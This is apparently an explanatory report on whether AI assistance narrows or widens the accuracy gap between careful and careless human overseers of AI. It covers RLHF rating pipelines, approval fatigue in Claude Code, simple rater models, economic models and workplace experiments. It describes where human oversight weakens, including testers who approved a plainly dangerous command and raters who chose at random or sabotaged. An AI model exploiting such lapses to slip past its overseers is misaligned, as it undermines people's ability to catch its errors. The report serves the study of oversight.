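# Does AI assistance widen the gap between diligent and careless human overseers?

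## What human overseers do and how they differ in care

A human overseer is anyone who judges an AI system's output to help train or test the system, or to approve its actions so that bad ones can be stopped before they happen. Some overseers are contractors who rate chatbot answers all day. Others are programmers who click a button to approve a coding tool's actions before it touches their files.

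Human overseers differ a good deal in how carefully they check an AI's output. Many of them use AI assistance, which means anything an AI shows a person to help with a judgment, such as evidence, a criticism of the output, or a suggested answer. It is hard to say whether this help narrows or widens the gap between careful and careless overseers, partly because most research on the subject measures how good people are at judging and very little measures how hard they try.

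### Where human judgment comes in

Preference rating is the best-known job. Cox (2026) described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* how OpenAI's contractors read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT's replies. In an OpenAI study with a different format, about 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four replies to each prompt, then scored six possible criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10.

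Fact-checking is a narrower oversight task. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave raters single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. The raters searched the web and marked each sentence as accurate, inaccurate, unsupported, disputed or not in need of a source.

Annotators label items by category, such as whether a comment is abusive, and the labels are used to train or test models. Often a model now proposes the label and the annotator only accepts or corrects it, which is called pre-annotation.

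The last job is to approve the AI's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. In August 2026, the company made an automated check the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

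### One rating, from screen to training signal

Companies publish little about how they collect ratings. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the largest recent public sets are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection procedure step by step.

A rater sees a conversation between a user and a chatbot, followed by two candidate replies from different models. The average conversation is about 2,600 characters long and the average reply about 1,700, so a rater who reads everything has roughly a thousand words to read before checking anything. The rater then scores the pair from -3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). There is no zero, though the rater can declare both replies invalid. The rater also writes a reason of 10 to 50 words for the score. The rules encourage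 web searches and forbid the use of other language models.

Three to five people independently rate each pair of replies. Suppose five of them answer 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The NVIDIA team keeps the three scores that agree best (2, 2 and 1), averages them and rounds the result to 2, which means the second reply is better. The team discards a pair if anyone called both replies invalid or if the three closest scores are more than two steps apart. More than 6,400 people produced about 40,000 finished comparisons this way.

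Developers then use the comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned raw text predictors into assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure. First, people write examples of good answers, and developers train a language model to imitate them. Next, people compare the model's outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. Ouyang and colleagues used a team of only 40 contractors, yet raters preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times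 larger.

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each reply a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring option about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the raters' choices. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, lists the annotator's psychology, culture and rating interface among the factors reflected in that single score.

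A choice shows almost nothing about how much effort went into it. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor for several AI companies who admitted to giving "zero attention to the results" and either choosing at random or picking the worst reply on purpose. Picking the worst reply is sabotage and takes some attention, whereas choosing at random is pure carelessness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, random choices pull the difference between two scores towards zero, as if people had no preference.

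### Diligence and skill

Diligence is how often and how thoroughly a person does the checking a task calls for. Skill is how likely they are to reach the right answer when they check. The literature on RLHF often doesn't distinguish the two. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes that annotators differ in "reliability" and discusses methods for sending each question to the annotators with the most useful expertise, though this doesn't help if those annotators don't read the question.

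An example with four imaginary reviewers and invented figures shows why the difference matters. Each reviewer must say whether an AI's answer is right or wrong, and has a 50% chance of being correct on a case they don't check.

| | Careful: checks 90% of cases | Careless: checks 30% of cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled: right 90% of the time when checking | 86% correct | 62% correct | 24 points |
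| Unskilled: right 70% of the time when checking | 68% correct | 56% correct | 12 points |

The careful novice is more accurate than the careless expert. An entrance test, such as the screening test Ouyang and colleagues used to choose their contractors, would rank the expert higher, because nearly everybody tries hard on such tests. Training would help the novice but do little for the expert, whose problem is leaving 70% of cases unread. The gap, meaning the difference in accuracy between diligent and careless people on the same cases, is also twice as wide among skilled people, because checking improves accuracy more when the checker is good at it.

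Trust in AI is also distinct from care in overseeing it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as an observable action. A person may think highly of a system and still check its work, and a cynic may carelessly reject its output unread. Familiarity is different from all of these, since someone can use a chatbot every day for years without opening a source it cites.

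An overseer's diligence can change with the situation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of its proposed plans. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate is partly justified. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session in which one request was plainly dangerous, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after fifty or more prompts.

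That decline looks like fading care, since people don't forget over an afternoon what a destructive command looks like, but it could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous request, so the early and late figures compare different people, and those who had reached fifty prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic published the numbers to justify replacing the prompts.

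Working conditions also affect how careful overseers are. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes the *Guardian*'s account of a rater of Google's AI products who had to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. A rater with so little time may skip a source they would have opened if they had half an hour.

### What researchers measure instead

Hardly anyone observes diligence directly. Researchers use stand-ins, and each of them misses something.

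Time on task is the easiest measure of care to collect, and it works well for identifying people who rush. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who program with AI, estimated that an attentive respondent would need at least about four minutes and treated anyone faster as inattentive. The median was 9.8 minutes. Above such a minimum, time is harder to interpret. Crowd workers who judged the truth of statements in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) spent far less time and ran fewer searches on later statements, which could reflect boredom and fatigue or improvement at the task. Time also doesn't reliably reveal deference to an AI. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a model's suggested labels adopted them heavily but worked no faster.

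Need for cognition is a questionnaire score for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and conscientiousness is one for how orderly and dependable they are. Both are self-reports of what people are like in general, so they don't measure what people did on the task. Someone who enjoys hard thinking may still be bored by reviewing dozens of chatbot replies. People who enjoy hard thinking also tend to be better at it, and a study without a separate test of skill can't distinguish the enjoyment from the skill. Need for cognition is still often the closest measure of diligence that a study contains.

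Attention checks come closer to measuring behaviour. For example, survey instructions might require respondents to tick both red and green as their favourite colours, whatever they really prefer. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, examined four such questions from an earlier experiment. Between 69% and 81% of respondents passed each one, but the correlations between any two checks were only 0.41 to 0.47. Careless people sometimes pass by luck, and attentive people sometimes fail because they misread an instruction. Software also adds errors. In *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026), a check of this kind flagged 41 people, but 33 of them had just left it blank, and the 8 who really failed had still written substantive answers elsewhere.

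The versions that rating projects use are also rather easy. In the tests for *Community Alignment*, a preference dataset from 3,603 annotators, a prompt might ask for a school science essay, and only one reply would be an essay, while the others concerned a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the project removed annotators who failed twice in training, and dropped more than 350 people for repeated failures on this and other quality checks. Such tests weed out people who don't read at all, but they can't separate a rater who looks up a doubtful claim from one who reads both replies and picks the better-written one. Gold items, which are real cases with a known answer that managers mix into the work, are a harder test, but a wrong answer on one may come from a lack of skill rather than a lack of care.

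Copying from an AI can be a sign of carelessness, but an unreliable one. Liu and colleagues planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 participants. Those who let more of the errors through tended to skip the initial reading of the task and paste whole sections, while those who caught more of them read the task first and edited what they pasted. But a person can also paste a paragraph after verifying every line, and plenty of copying goes unnoticed. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers had noticed AI-written ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed them. When the whole job is to click one of six numbers, a rater who takes the number from a chatbot leaves no text that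 could look suspicious.

### What the AI can show

Scalable oversight is the use of AI to help people supervise AI systems whose work they could not judge well alone. Jain and colleagues call it amplified oversight because "scalable" can also mean covering a very large number of cases. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) described the worry behind the approach, which is that models may become so capable that people can no longer supervise their work accurately.

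The help comes in many forms. Jain and colleagues built a fact-checking assistant whose output they could reveal piece by piece, and their pieces, with critique and pre-annotation added, run roughly from the least leading to the most:

- Search results: the queries that the AI ran, with links and snippets.
- Evidence: passages that the AI selected, quoted word for word from web pages.
- Critique: a list of possible flaws in the output.
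- Debate: two opposed cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate".
- Reasoning: the sentence broken into separate claims, with an account of how the evidence bears on each.
- Judgment: the AI's own verdict, or in labelling work a pre-annotation.
- Confidence: a figure, such as 65%, for how likely the verdict is to be right.

A rater who receives a verdict with a confidence score can finish the task without reading anything else, but one who receives only quotations still has to read them and decide.

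Banning AI assistance doesn't guarantee that raters work without it. OpenAI's contractors aren't allowed to use AI in their work, but one of them told Cox that people do it "all the time" and lose their jobs over it. Their reviewers look for repetitive wording and very quick completion, but can't use AI-detection software, which an internal document calls unreliable.

### Two rival expectations

One expectation is that AI help narrows the gap by doing the careless reviewer's work. In the table above, a case that nobody checks has a 50% chance of being judged correctly. If an assistant that is usually right shows its verdict, a reviewer who merely clicks "agree" does much better than that. A careful reviewer gains less because they already get most cases right. Researchers who study skill use the term "levelling" for the equivalent pattern, in which weaker performers improve more than stronger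 ones.

Alternatively, AI assistance may widen the gap. The assistant's quotations and reasoning make each check more productive, which mainly helps people who check. They also give other reviewers a plausible excuse to stop checking, a habit that psychologists study as automation bias. A careless reviewer who used to examine three cases in ten might now examine one and accept the assistant's answers in the rest, including the wrong ones.

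The effect of AI assistance depends largely on how much checking people give up once they have an answer in front of them. Someone who never checked has nothing to give up and can be no more wrong than the assistant. The greater concern is a reviewer who used to check a fair number of cases, was good at it, and now sees no need.

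## How the same help can narrow the gap on average and widen it where the AI is wrong

AI help can make a careless rater almost as accurate as a careful one on average, yet leave the careless rater much further behind on the cases the AI gets wrong. A small model with invented numbers shows how.

### Two raters and one assistant

Take two raters who are equally skilled and differ only in diligence. Each has to decide whether an AI's answer is correct. Without help, a rater works through a case properly with probability d and is then right with probability s. Otherwise the rater guesses and is right with probability g. If Δd is the difference in how often the two raters check, then

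Gap without help = Δd(s − g).

The term in brackets is the value of a check, or how much more often a rater is right after checking than after guessing. Suppose the careful rater checks 90% of cases and the careless one checks 30%. If raters are right 80% of the time when they check and 50% when they guess, a check adds 30 percentage points to accuracy, and the gap in accuracy between the two raters is 18 points.

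Now an assistant shows both raters its own verdict, which is right with probability a. A rater who doesn't check simply copies it. A rater who does check is right with probability r on AI-right cases, where the assistant's answer is correct, and with probability w on AI-wrong cases, where it isn't. The gaps become

Gap with help, all cases = Δd[(1 − a)w − a(1 − r)]

Gap with help, AI-wrong cases = Δd·w.

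In the longer formula, (1 − a)w is the share of cases in which a check corrects the assistant, and a(1 − r) is the share in which a check leads the rater to overrule a correct verdict.

Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and checkers are right in 95% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong. The 60% is lower than the 80% they get without help because a wrong verdict with plausible reasons misleads some of them.

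| | Careful rater | Careless rater | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, all cases | 77% | 59% | 18 points |
| With help, all cases | 91.4% | 90.5% | 0.9 points |
| With help, AI-right cases | 95.5% | 98.5% | −3 points |
| With help, AI-wrong cases | 54% | 18% | 36 points |

Checking the AI's answer now raises average accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, because copying it is already 90% accurate. When the AI is wrong, copying is never right, so checking raises accuracy by 60 percentage points.

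The two raters also make different mistakes. In 2,000 cases, the careful rater makes 173 errors, letting through 92 of the assistant's mistakes and overruling 81 of its correct verdicts. The careless rater makes 191 errors, 164 of which are mistakes let through. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, it hardly matters which rater does the job. But when reviewing a coding agent's requests to delete files, refusing a safe request wastes a minute, while approving a dangerous one may destroy a week's work. If a missed mistake does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the careless rater does about two-thirds more harm overall.

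The rise from 18 to 36 points assumes that raters without help would have found AI-wrong cases no harder than the others. If the AI fails mostly on cases that people also find hard, the unaided gap on those cases was below 18 points, and help widens it by more. Help widens it by less if the AI fails on cases that people find easy. In general, the gap on AI-wrong cases grows whenever w is larger than s − g.

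How much help widens the gap also depends on how often a blind guess is right. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study chose among five labels, so a guess would be right about 20% of the time if all five were equally common. With g at 20%, the gap without help is already 36 points and help doesn't widen it, though both raters still do 20 points worse on AI-wrong cases than they would alone. So part of the widening in the two-answer example comes from careless raters losing the cases they would have guessed right.

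### When the assistant gets worse or the careless check less

The overall gap depends heavily on the assistant's accuracy. The gap is 8.7 points at 70% accuracy and 16.5 at 50%. The assistant's help would widen it beyond the original 18 points only if the assistant were wrong more than half the time. Above about 92% accuracy, the careless rater does slightly better than the diligent one, because the diligent rater then overrules more correct verdicts than wrong ones. On cases where the AI is wrong, the gap is 36 points at every accuracy level.

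This makes experiments hard to compare with ordinary work. A researcher who wants plenty of AI errors to study might choose test cases so that the AI is wrong on half of them, and find a gap of 16.5 points. A company with the same raters and assistant, but where the AI is wrong on one case in ten, would find a gap of less than one point.

The example so far assumes that raters check as often with help as without it. Suppose instead that the careless rater's checking drops from 30% of cases to 10% with help. Their overall accuracy falls from 90.5% to 90.2%, which a manager would probably never notice. On cases where the AI is wrong, their accuracy falls from 18% to 6%, and the gap with the diligent rater grows to 48 points.

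The careful rater may also start checking less. If they drop from checking 90% of cases to 50%, while the careless one stays at 30%, the gap on AI-wrong cases is only 12 points, smaller than it was without help. But the smaller gap isn't an improvement, because it comes from the careful rater catching 30% of the assistant's mistakes instead of 54%.

### How a study can get the gap wrong

Even a study that separates AI-right from AI-wrong cases can mislead about the gap, partly because scores have a ceiling. A careful rater who starts at 77% can gain at most 23 points, while a careless one who starts at 59% can gain 41. A good assistant will therefore tend to narrow the gap on any test that careful people nearly pass unaided. That narrowing is real, but it is weak evidence about harder cases, where careful people have more room to improve.

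Whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio can also change the conclusion. On AI-wrong cases in the example, the raters' error rates go from 23% and 41% without help to 46% and 82% with it. The gap in points doubles, but the ratio of their error rates stays at 1.8, and the ratio of their correct answers rises from 1.3 to 3. Points are usually the most useful measure for oversight, because they show how many more mistakes get through when one person does the checking instead of the other.

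Regression to the mean can make AI assistance appear to narrow the gap between raters when it has no such effect. If a researcher scores a hundred raters, all exactly 70% accurate, on 20 cases each, the better-scoring half will average about 16 points more than the other half by luck alone. That difference will disappear when everyone does a second session with an AI assistant, and the assistant will appear to have closed the gap. To rule this out, the researcher needs a control group that does the second session without AI, or a separate measure for sorting people into careful and careless.

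Outside experiments, people often choose whether to use AI. If only the careless rater in the example used the assistant, they would score 90.5% against the careful rater's unaided 77%, and carelessness would look like an advantage. Assigning access to the assistant at random removes this problem, but an experiment still covers only the tasks it assigns. Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that such experiments hold the tasks fixed, so they can't show much about juniors and seniors who normally do different work. The same limit applies to a rating project that sends its hardest cases to its most careful people.

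The hardest problem to solve is that researchers rarely randomise diligence. They can randomly choose who gets an assistant but not who is a careful person, and careful people often differ in skill too. In the earlier example of four reviewers, the careful expert beat the careless novice by 30 points, and only part of that gap came from diligence. Researchers can randomise pay, deadlines or instructions, which change how much people check, but it is uncertain whether someone who hurries because of a deadline responds to AI help in the same way as someone who always hurries.

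### A spread that shrinks and then grows

Even a perfectly run experiment would measure the effect of only one assistant at one level of quality. In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) show why the effect might reverse as the tool improves, although their model concerns ability rather than diligence.

They imagine a person who improves a piece of work in rounds. In each round the person may spot something to improve, an ability the economists call opportunity judgment. Having spotted something, the person decides how much effort to put into it, and their implementation skill determines how far that effort goes. The work ends when they spot nothing more. With the particular functions the economists choose, the value a person gets from the whole process is

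V = Γ(k·skill + θ/skill),

where θ is the quality of the tool, Γ grows with opportunity judgment, and k depends on what a successful improvement is worth and how well the person can exploit it. Because θ is divided by skill, someone with half the skill gets twice the boost.

Suppose a skilled person gets a value of 100 without the tool and someone with half the skill gets 50. A tool that adds 20 for the skilled person adds 40 for the less skilled one, so the difference falls from 50 to 30. Now take two equally skilled people, one with twice the Γ of the other, who get 200 and 100 without the tool. The same tool raises those values to 240 and 120, so the difference grows from 100 to 120.

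When people vary in both respects, the spread of benefits can follow a U shape. It shrinks at first, as the tool makes up for weak skills, and later grows, as people with good judgment put the tool to more use. For this to happen, skill has to vary enough compared with judgment. The exact condition is

1 + CV² < mean(skill) × mean(1/skill),

where CV is the standard deviation of Γ divided by its mean. If everyone has the same skill, the right-hand side equals 1, the condition fails, and a better tool always increases the spread. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the levelling researchers have found so far may belong to the early part of the curve. They also note that inequality relative to the average can fall while inequality in absolute terms rises, which is the problem of points and ratios again.

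Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, distinguish this U shape from their own result, in which people choose their effort and their skills diverge over time even though the AI stays the same. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find a similar curve in a different setting, where workers either do a task themselves or hand it to the technology. The effect on inequality depends on how the technology compares with the workers and on whether people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. In many of the cases they study, inequality falls and then rises as the technology improves, though another version of the paper adds that it can instead rise and then fall. So even if AI narrows the gap in today's experiments, that is weak evidence about how better AI will affect it.

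The U shape describes who benefits from the tool, but it doesn't predict whose work will be accurate. With the functions that Agrawal and colleagues use, people with a better tool cut their effort until each improvement is exactly as likely to succeed as before, so the whole gain is saved effort.

Opportunity judgment resembles diligence in that both determine how often a person acts. AI help nearly closes the overall gap in the two-rater example, however, whereas the analogy implies that it should always widen the gap between equally skilled people. The two cases differ because a rater who checks nothing can still copy the assistant's verdict, while a person who spots no opportunity gets no benefit from the economists' tool. If the assistant showed only evidence and no verdict, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% when a rater checked and leaving it at 50% when a rater guessed, the overall gap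 between the two raters would grow from 18 points to 24.

### Small differences in catching errors

The two-rater model takes each person's rate of checking as given. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, workers choose whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI and, if they delegate, how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who catches an error redoes the task.

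Workers differ in how much effort they need to do the task by hand (efficiency) and in how many errors they catch for a given effort (verification reliability). Each worker chooses the option that best balances the rewards of success against the effort required. The employer cares more about success than the worker does and less about the worker's effort.

Everyone ends up working by hand, delegating without checking, or delegating and checking. No one delegates only some of their tasks, because a worker's return rises or falls in proportion to the share they delegate. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating them all. A tiny difference in ability can therefore move someone from delegating nothing to delegating everything.

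In the paper's illustrative figures, a worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI succeeds 65% of the time. A worker whose efficiency is 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 does everything by hand if their verification reliability is 0.20. If it is 0.21, the same worker delegates everything and catches about 14% of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls from 75% to 69%. The worker is slightly better off, because light checking is less trouble than doing the job, but the employer is worse off.

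Success rises back above 75%, the rate for manual work, only when reliability exceeds about 0.41, and it reaches 81% at a reliability of 1. The AI therefore helps the more reliable checkers and hurts the middling ones, while the least reliable keep working by hand. A more accurate AI can hurt the least reliable too. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a worker with the same efficiency and a reliability of 0.10 stops working by hand and accepts the AI's output unchecked, so their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

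The sudden jump depends on assuming that returns are proportional to delegation. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises faster the more a worker delegates, some workers delegate only part of their tasks and the change becomes gradual, though strong checkers still gain and some weaker ones lose.

There is little evidence yet that real workers behave this way. Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with the AI's output, and the AI alone did so in 14. The average time per case fell by about a third with the AI's output. A difference of two cases is too small to establish much, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it.

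In the model, verification reliability is a skill, and nobody is lazy by nature. People who check little do so because they gain little from it. But in the illustrative example, the number of errors a worker catches depends on reliability multiplied by effort, and the burden of checking is proportional to effort. A worker who finds checking twice as tiresome therefore gets the same results as one who is half as good at it. The same sharp divide could separate two equally skilled people if one dislikes checking a little more.

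## Workplace experiments on who gains from AI help

Most workplace experiments find that AI help improves the work of weak performers more than that of strong ones. But they sort people by earlier results, experience or education, and hardly ever by how carefully they check. The implications for careful and careless overseers therefore depend on how the weaker workers caught up, since only some ways of catching up would also work for a careless person.

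### Experiments in which weaker workers caught up

The best-known field evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 support agents for a business software company while the company gradually introduced a chat assistant built on GPT-3. The assistant suggested replies during each conversation, and agents could send, edit or ignore them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more customer issues per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced agents improved by about 30%, and assisted agents with two months in the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little.

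The assistant seems to have passed on the habits of good agents. After it arrived, low-skilled agents' messages began to resemble those of high-skilled agents, and agents who followed the suggestions more closely gained more. Agents also kept some of their gains during software outages, when they had no suggestions, so they had probably learned something. More worryingly, the top agents followed the suggestions increasingly closely over time, although this made their conversations slightly worse. These agents may have stopped weighing each suggestion, or they may have accepted slightly worse replies in exchange for speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured skill and experience, not diligence.

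A randomised experiment at Alibaba found that AI help did more harm to the top agents. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents who handle refunds, exchanges and late deliveries on the shopping platform Taobao, often in several chats at once. The assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and agents could again use or ignore its messages. On average, agents with the assistant worked faster and got better customer ratings, but their customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

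Ni and colleagues divided the agents into fifths by their earlier ratings. The weaker agents gained most, while agents in the top fifth got lower ratings than before and had more customers come back with the same problem. The gap in ratings therefore narrowed partly because the best agents got worse. The gap between two raters would also narrow if the careful one stopped checking. When top agents used the assistant, they spent longer away from the chat and replied more slowly in its later stages. Ni and colleagues suggest that the tool disrupted their way of working. Time away from a chat is one of the few signs of attention that any of these experiments recorded, but an agent who turns to another waiting customer isn't necessarily being careless.

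In professional writing, AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger writers much more simply, because most people handed in what it wrote. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023 and gave each two writing tasks typical of their occupation, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results without knowing who had used it.

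ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to about 16 and raised grades by 0.45 standard deviations. The correlation between grades on the two tasks was 0.41 among people without ChatGPT but only 0.14 among those with access, so a person's unaided grade was a weak predictor of how well they would do with AI. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference, because the control group also did a second task.

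A third of the people with access to ChatGPT said they had submitted its first output unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most were active for less than two. Longer editing didn't lead to better grades, and evaluators graded the work of people who used ChatGPT no higher than raw ChatGPT output. An extra payment for top grades made almost no difference to how much time people saved.

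Noy and Zhang sorted people by an unaided grade, which reflects both skill and effort. Editing times are direct evidence of effort, and people who spent longer editing the draft did no better than those who spent less time. However, the tasks called for clear, fairly generic prose and didn't require factual accuracy, so careful people had few errors to find. Noy and Zhang left accuracy out partly because checking the facts in open-ended research would have cost too much.

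The largest gap in these experiments was between people with different levels of education. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem and a short report with text, a figure and a table. They had to reply with a diagnosis and a solution. About half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that had already been given the report.

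Without AI, people who had completed more than half of a university or similar course outscored the others by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, their lead was 0.139, a quarter of its original size and small enough to be due to chance. The less educated gained 1.242 standard deviations from AI, and the more educated gained 0.834. A ceiling on the scores explains little of this narrowing, because only 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated came close to full marks with AI. An AI model graded the answers, but two economics students graded a tenth of them by hand, and their grades largely matched the model's.

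The experiment comes closer than the others to isolating skill. Without AI, the two education groups spent almost the same time on the task (10.7 and 10.4 minutes), so there is no sign that the less educated tried less hard. Among people who used the assistant, 64% of answers included a complete passage pasted from it, and the less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste one.

Pasting didn't prevent people from understanding the problem. All participants answered questions about the task without AI, and the less educated did slightly better if they had used AI earlier. The more educated led by 0.200 standard deviations in the group that had used AI and by 0.300 in the group that never had it. This difference could be due to chance. The questions came straight after the task, so they show little about the effects of long use, which studies of students examine more directly.

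### Experiments in which stronger workers pulled ahead

Running a business is much more open-ended than replying to one email. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, including farmers and people running restaurants and internet cafés. Half got a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, which answered most questions with three to five suggestions. The others got business guides, which only one owner mentioned when describing changes to their business. The researchers warned users that the assistant could be wrong and encouraged them to think carefully about which advice to follow.

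On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue and profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The loss is the more certain result.

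The two groups of owners used the assistant in much the same way but acted on different advice. The median number of messages was nine among weak performers and eight among strong ones, and the median owner in each group received 15 pieces of advice. Without the assistant, 41% of weak performers mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, and the assistant raised that share by 12 percentage points. It had no such effect on strong performers, who adopted more specific ideas, such as another source of power during blackouts or gaming accessories to rent out in an internet café.

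David Holtz, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to expertise. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," he says in Columbia Business School's *AI widening gap between high and low performers*. Skill may well be the explanation, but the results also fit one based on care. Cutting prices is easy, but comparing fifteen suggestions and adapting one to a particular shop takes work. Otis and colleagues recorded each owner's conscientiousness before the experiment, but their preregistered comparisons grouped owners by business performance, gender and earlier use of ChatGPT. The existing data may therefore allow a rough test of whether conscientious owners chose better advice.

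Roldán-Monés's study of a university debating competition also found that stronger debaters gained more from AI help. Cruces and colleagues, who describe the study briefly, say the result is consistent with differences in people's ability to get value out of the AI. The study sorted debaters by ability, so it concerns skill rather than diligence. Debating also leaves much of the work to the speakers, who still have to choose among arguments and answer their opponents.

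In an experiment with 758 management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that help from GPT-4 improved work on some tasks and worsened it on others. On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, initially weaker consultants improved by about 43% and stronger ones by 17%, which Lichtinger cites as a typical case of AI narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI help can make consultants' work worse on tasks outside the AI's capabilities.

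The consultants' results show that AI help can make work worse on average, but that alone doesn't show who is harmed most or whether the gap between consultants widens. If every consultant copies the same wrong answer, the gap disappears while everyone does badly. The gap widens only if some consultants reject the answer more often than others, which they might do because they know more or because they check more.

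### Whether the output can be used as it stands

The two groups of results differ mainly in whether people could use the AI's output as it was. ChatGPT's press releases were good enough to hand in, so everyone who handed one in got roughly the same grade. The Kenyan owners got both good and bad advice and couldn't act on all of it, so their results depended on which advice they followed.

The same assistant can help one person and harm another when its suggestions vary in quality. Suppose half of its suggestions raise a business's profit by 10% and the other half lower it by 10%. An owner who picks a good suggestion eight times in ten gains 6% on average, while one who picks a good suggestion three times in ten loses 4%. An owner who chooses at random gains nothing on average. If every suggestion raised profit by 10%, all three owners would gain equally. Otis and colleagues explain their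 result in a similar way, and argue that earlier experiments mostly used narrow tasks on which the AI's suggestions were either nearly all helpful or nearly all harmful.

*Unlocking productivity with generative AI* (OECD, 2025) reviews the experimental evidence and similarly concludes that the gains depend partly on users' expertise and their ability to evaluate the AI's output. This explanation fits the support agents less well, since they also had to decide whether to use each suggestion, and the weaker ones still gained most. Perhaps their poor judgment did little damage because most of the suggestions were good enough to send.

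Studies of programmers have found both patterns. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, in which a coding assistant helped the less experienced more, and a study of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones. Code can be ready to use or need a lot of checking, depending on the job, so the conflict doesn't refute the explanation. But it shows that occupation alone is a poor predictor of whether AI will narrow gaps in performance.

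The experiments also differ in more than how usable the AI's output was. The Kenyan study measured months of revenue and profit, whereas Noy and Zhang measured the quality of a single document. Otis and colleagues describe their analysis of what owners did with the advice as exploratory. A cleaner test would give the same people the same job and vary only how often they should reject the AI's output. The consultant study comes closest, since people in one profession worked on tasks that the AI could do and tasks that it couldn't.

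Overseers are more like the Kenyan owners, because their job is to find out which of the AI's output shouldn't be used as it is. An assistant that supplies a verdict makes this job look like the writing task, since the rater can submit the verdict and move on. But the rater still has to reject the verdict when it is wrong.

### People who know how good they are

To decide when to reject an AI's answer, people need some idea of their own accuracy as well as the AI's. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21. Two-thirds of the participants also saw an AI's estimate for half the photographs. The researchers told them the AI was better than the average person but not as good as the best.

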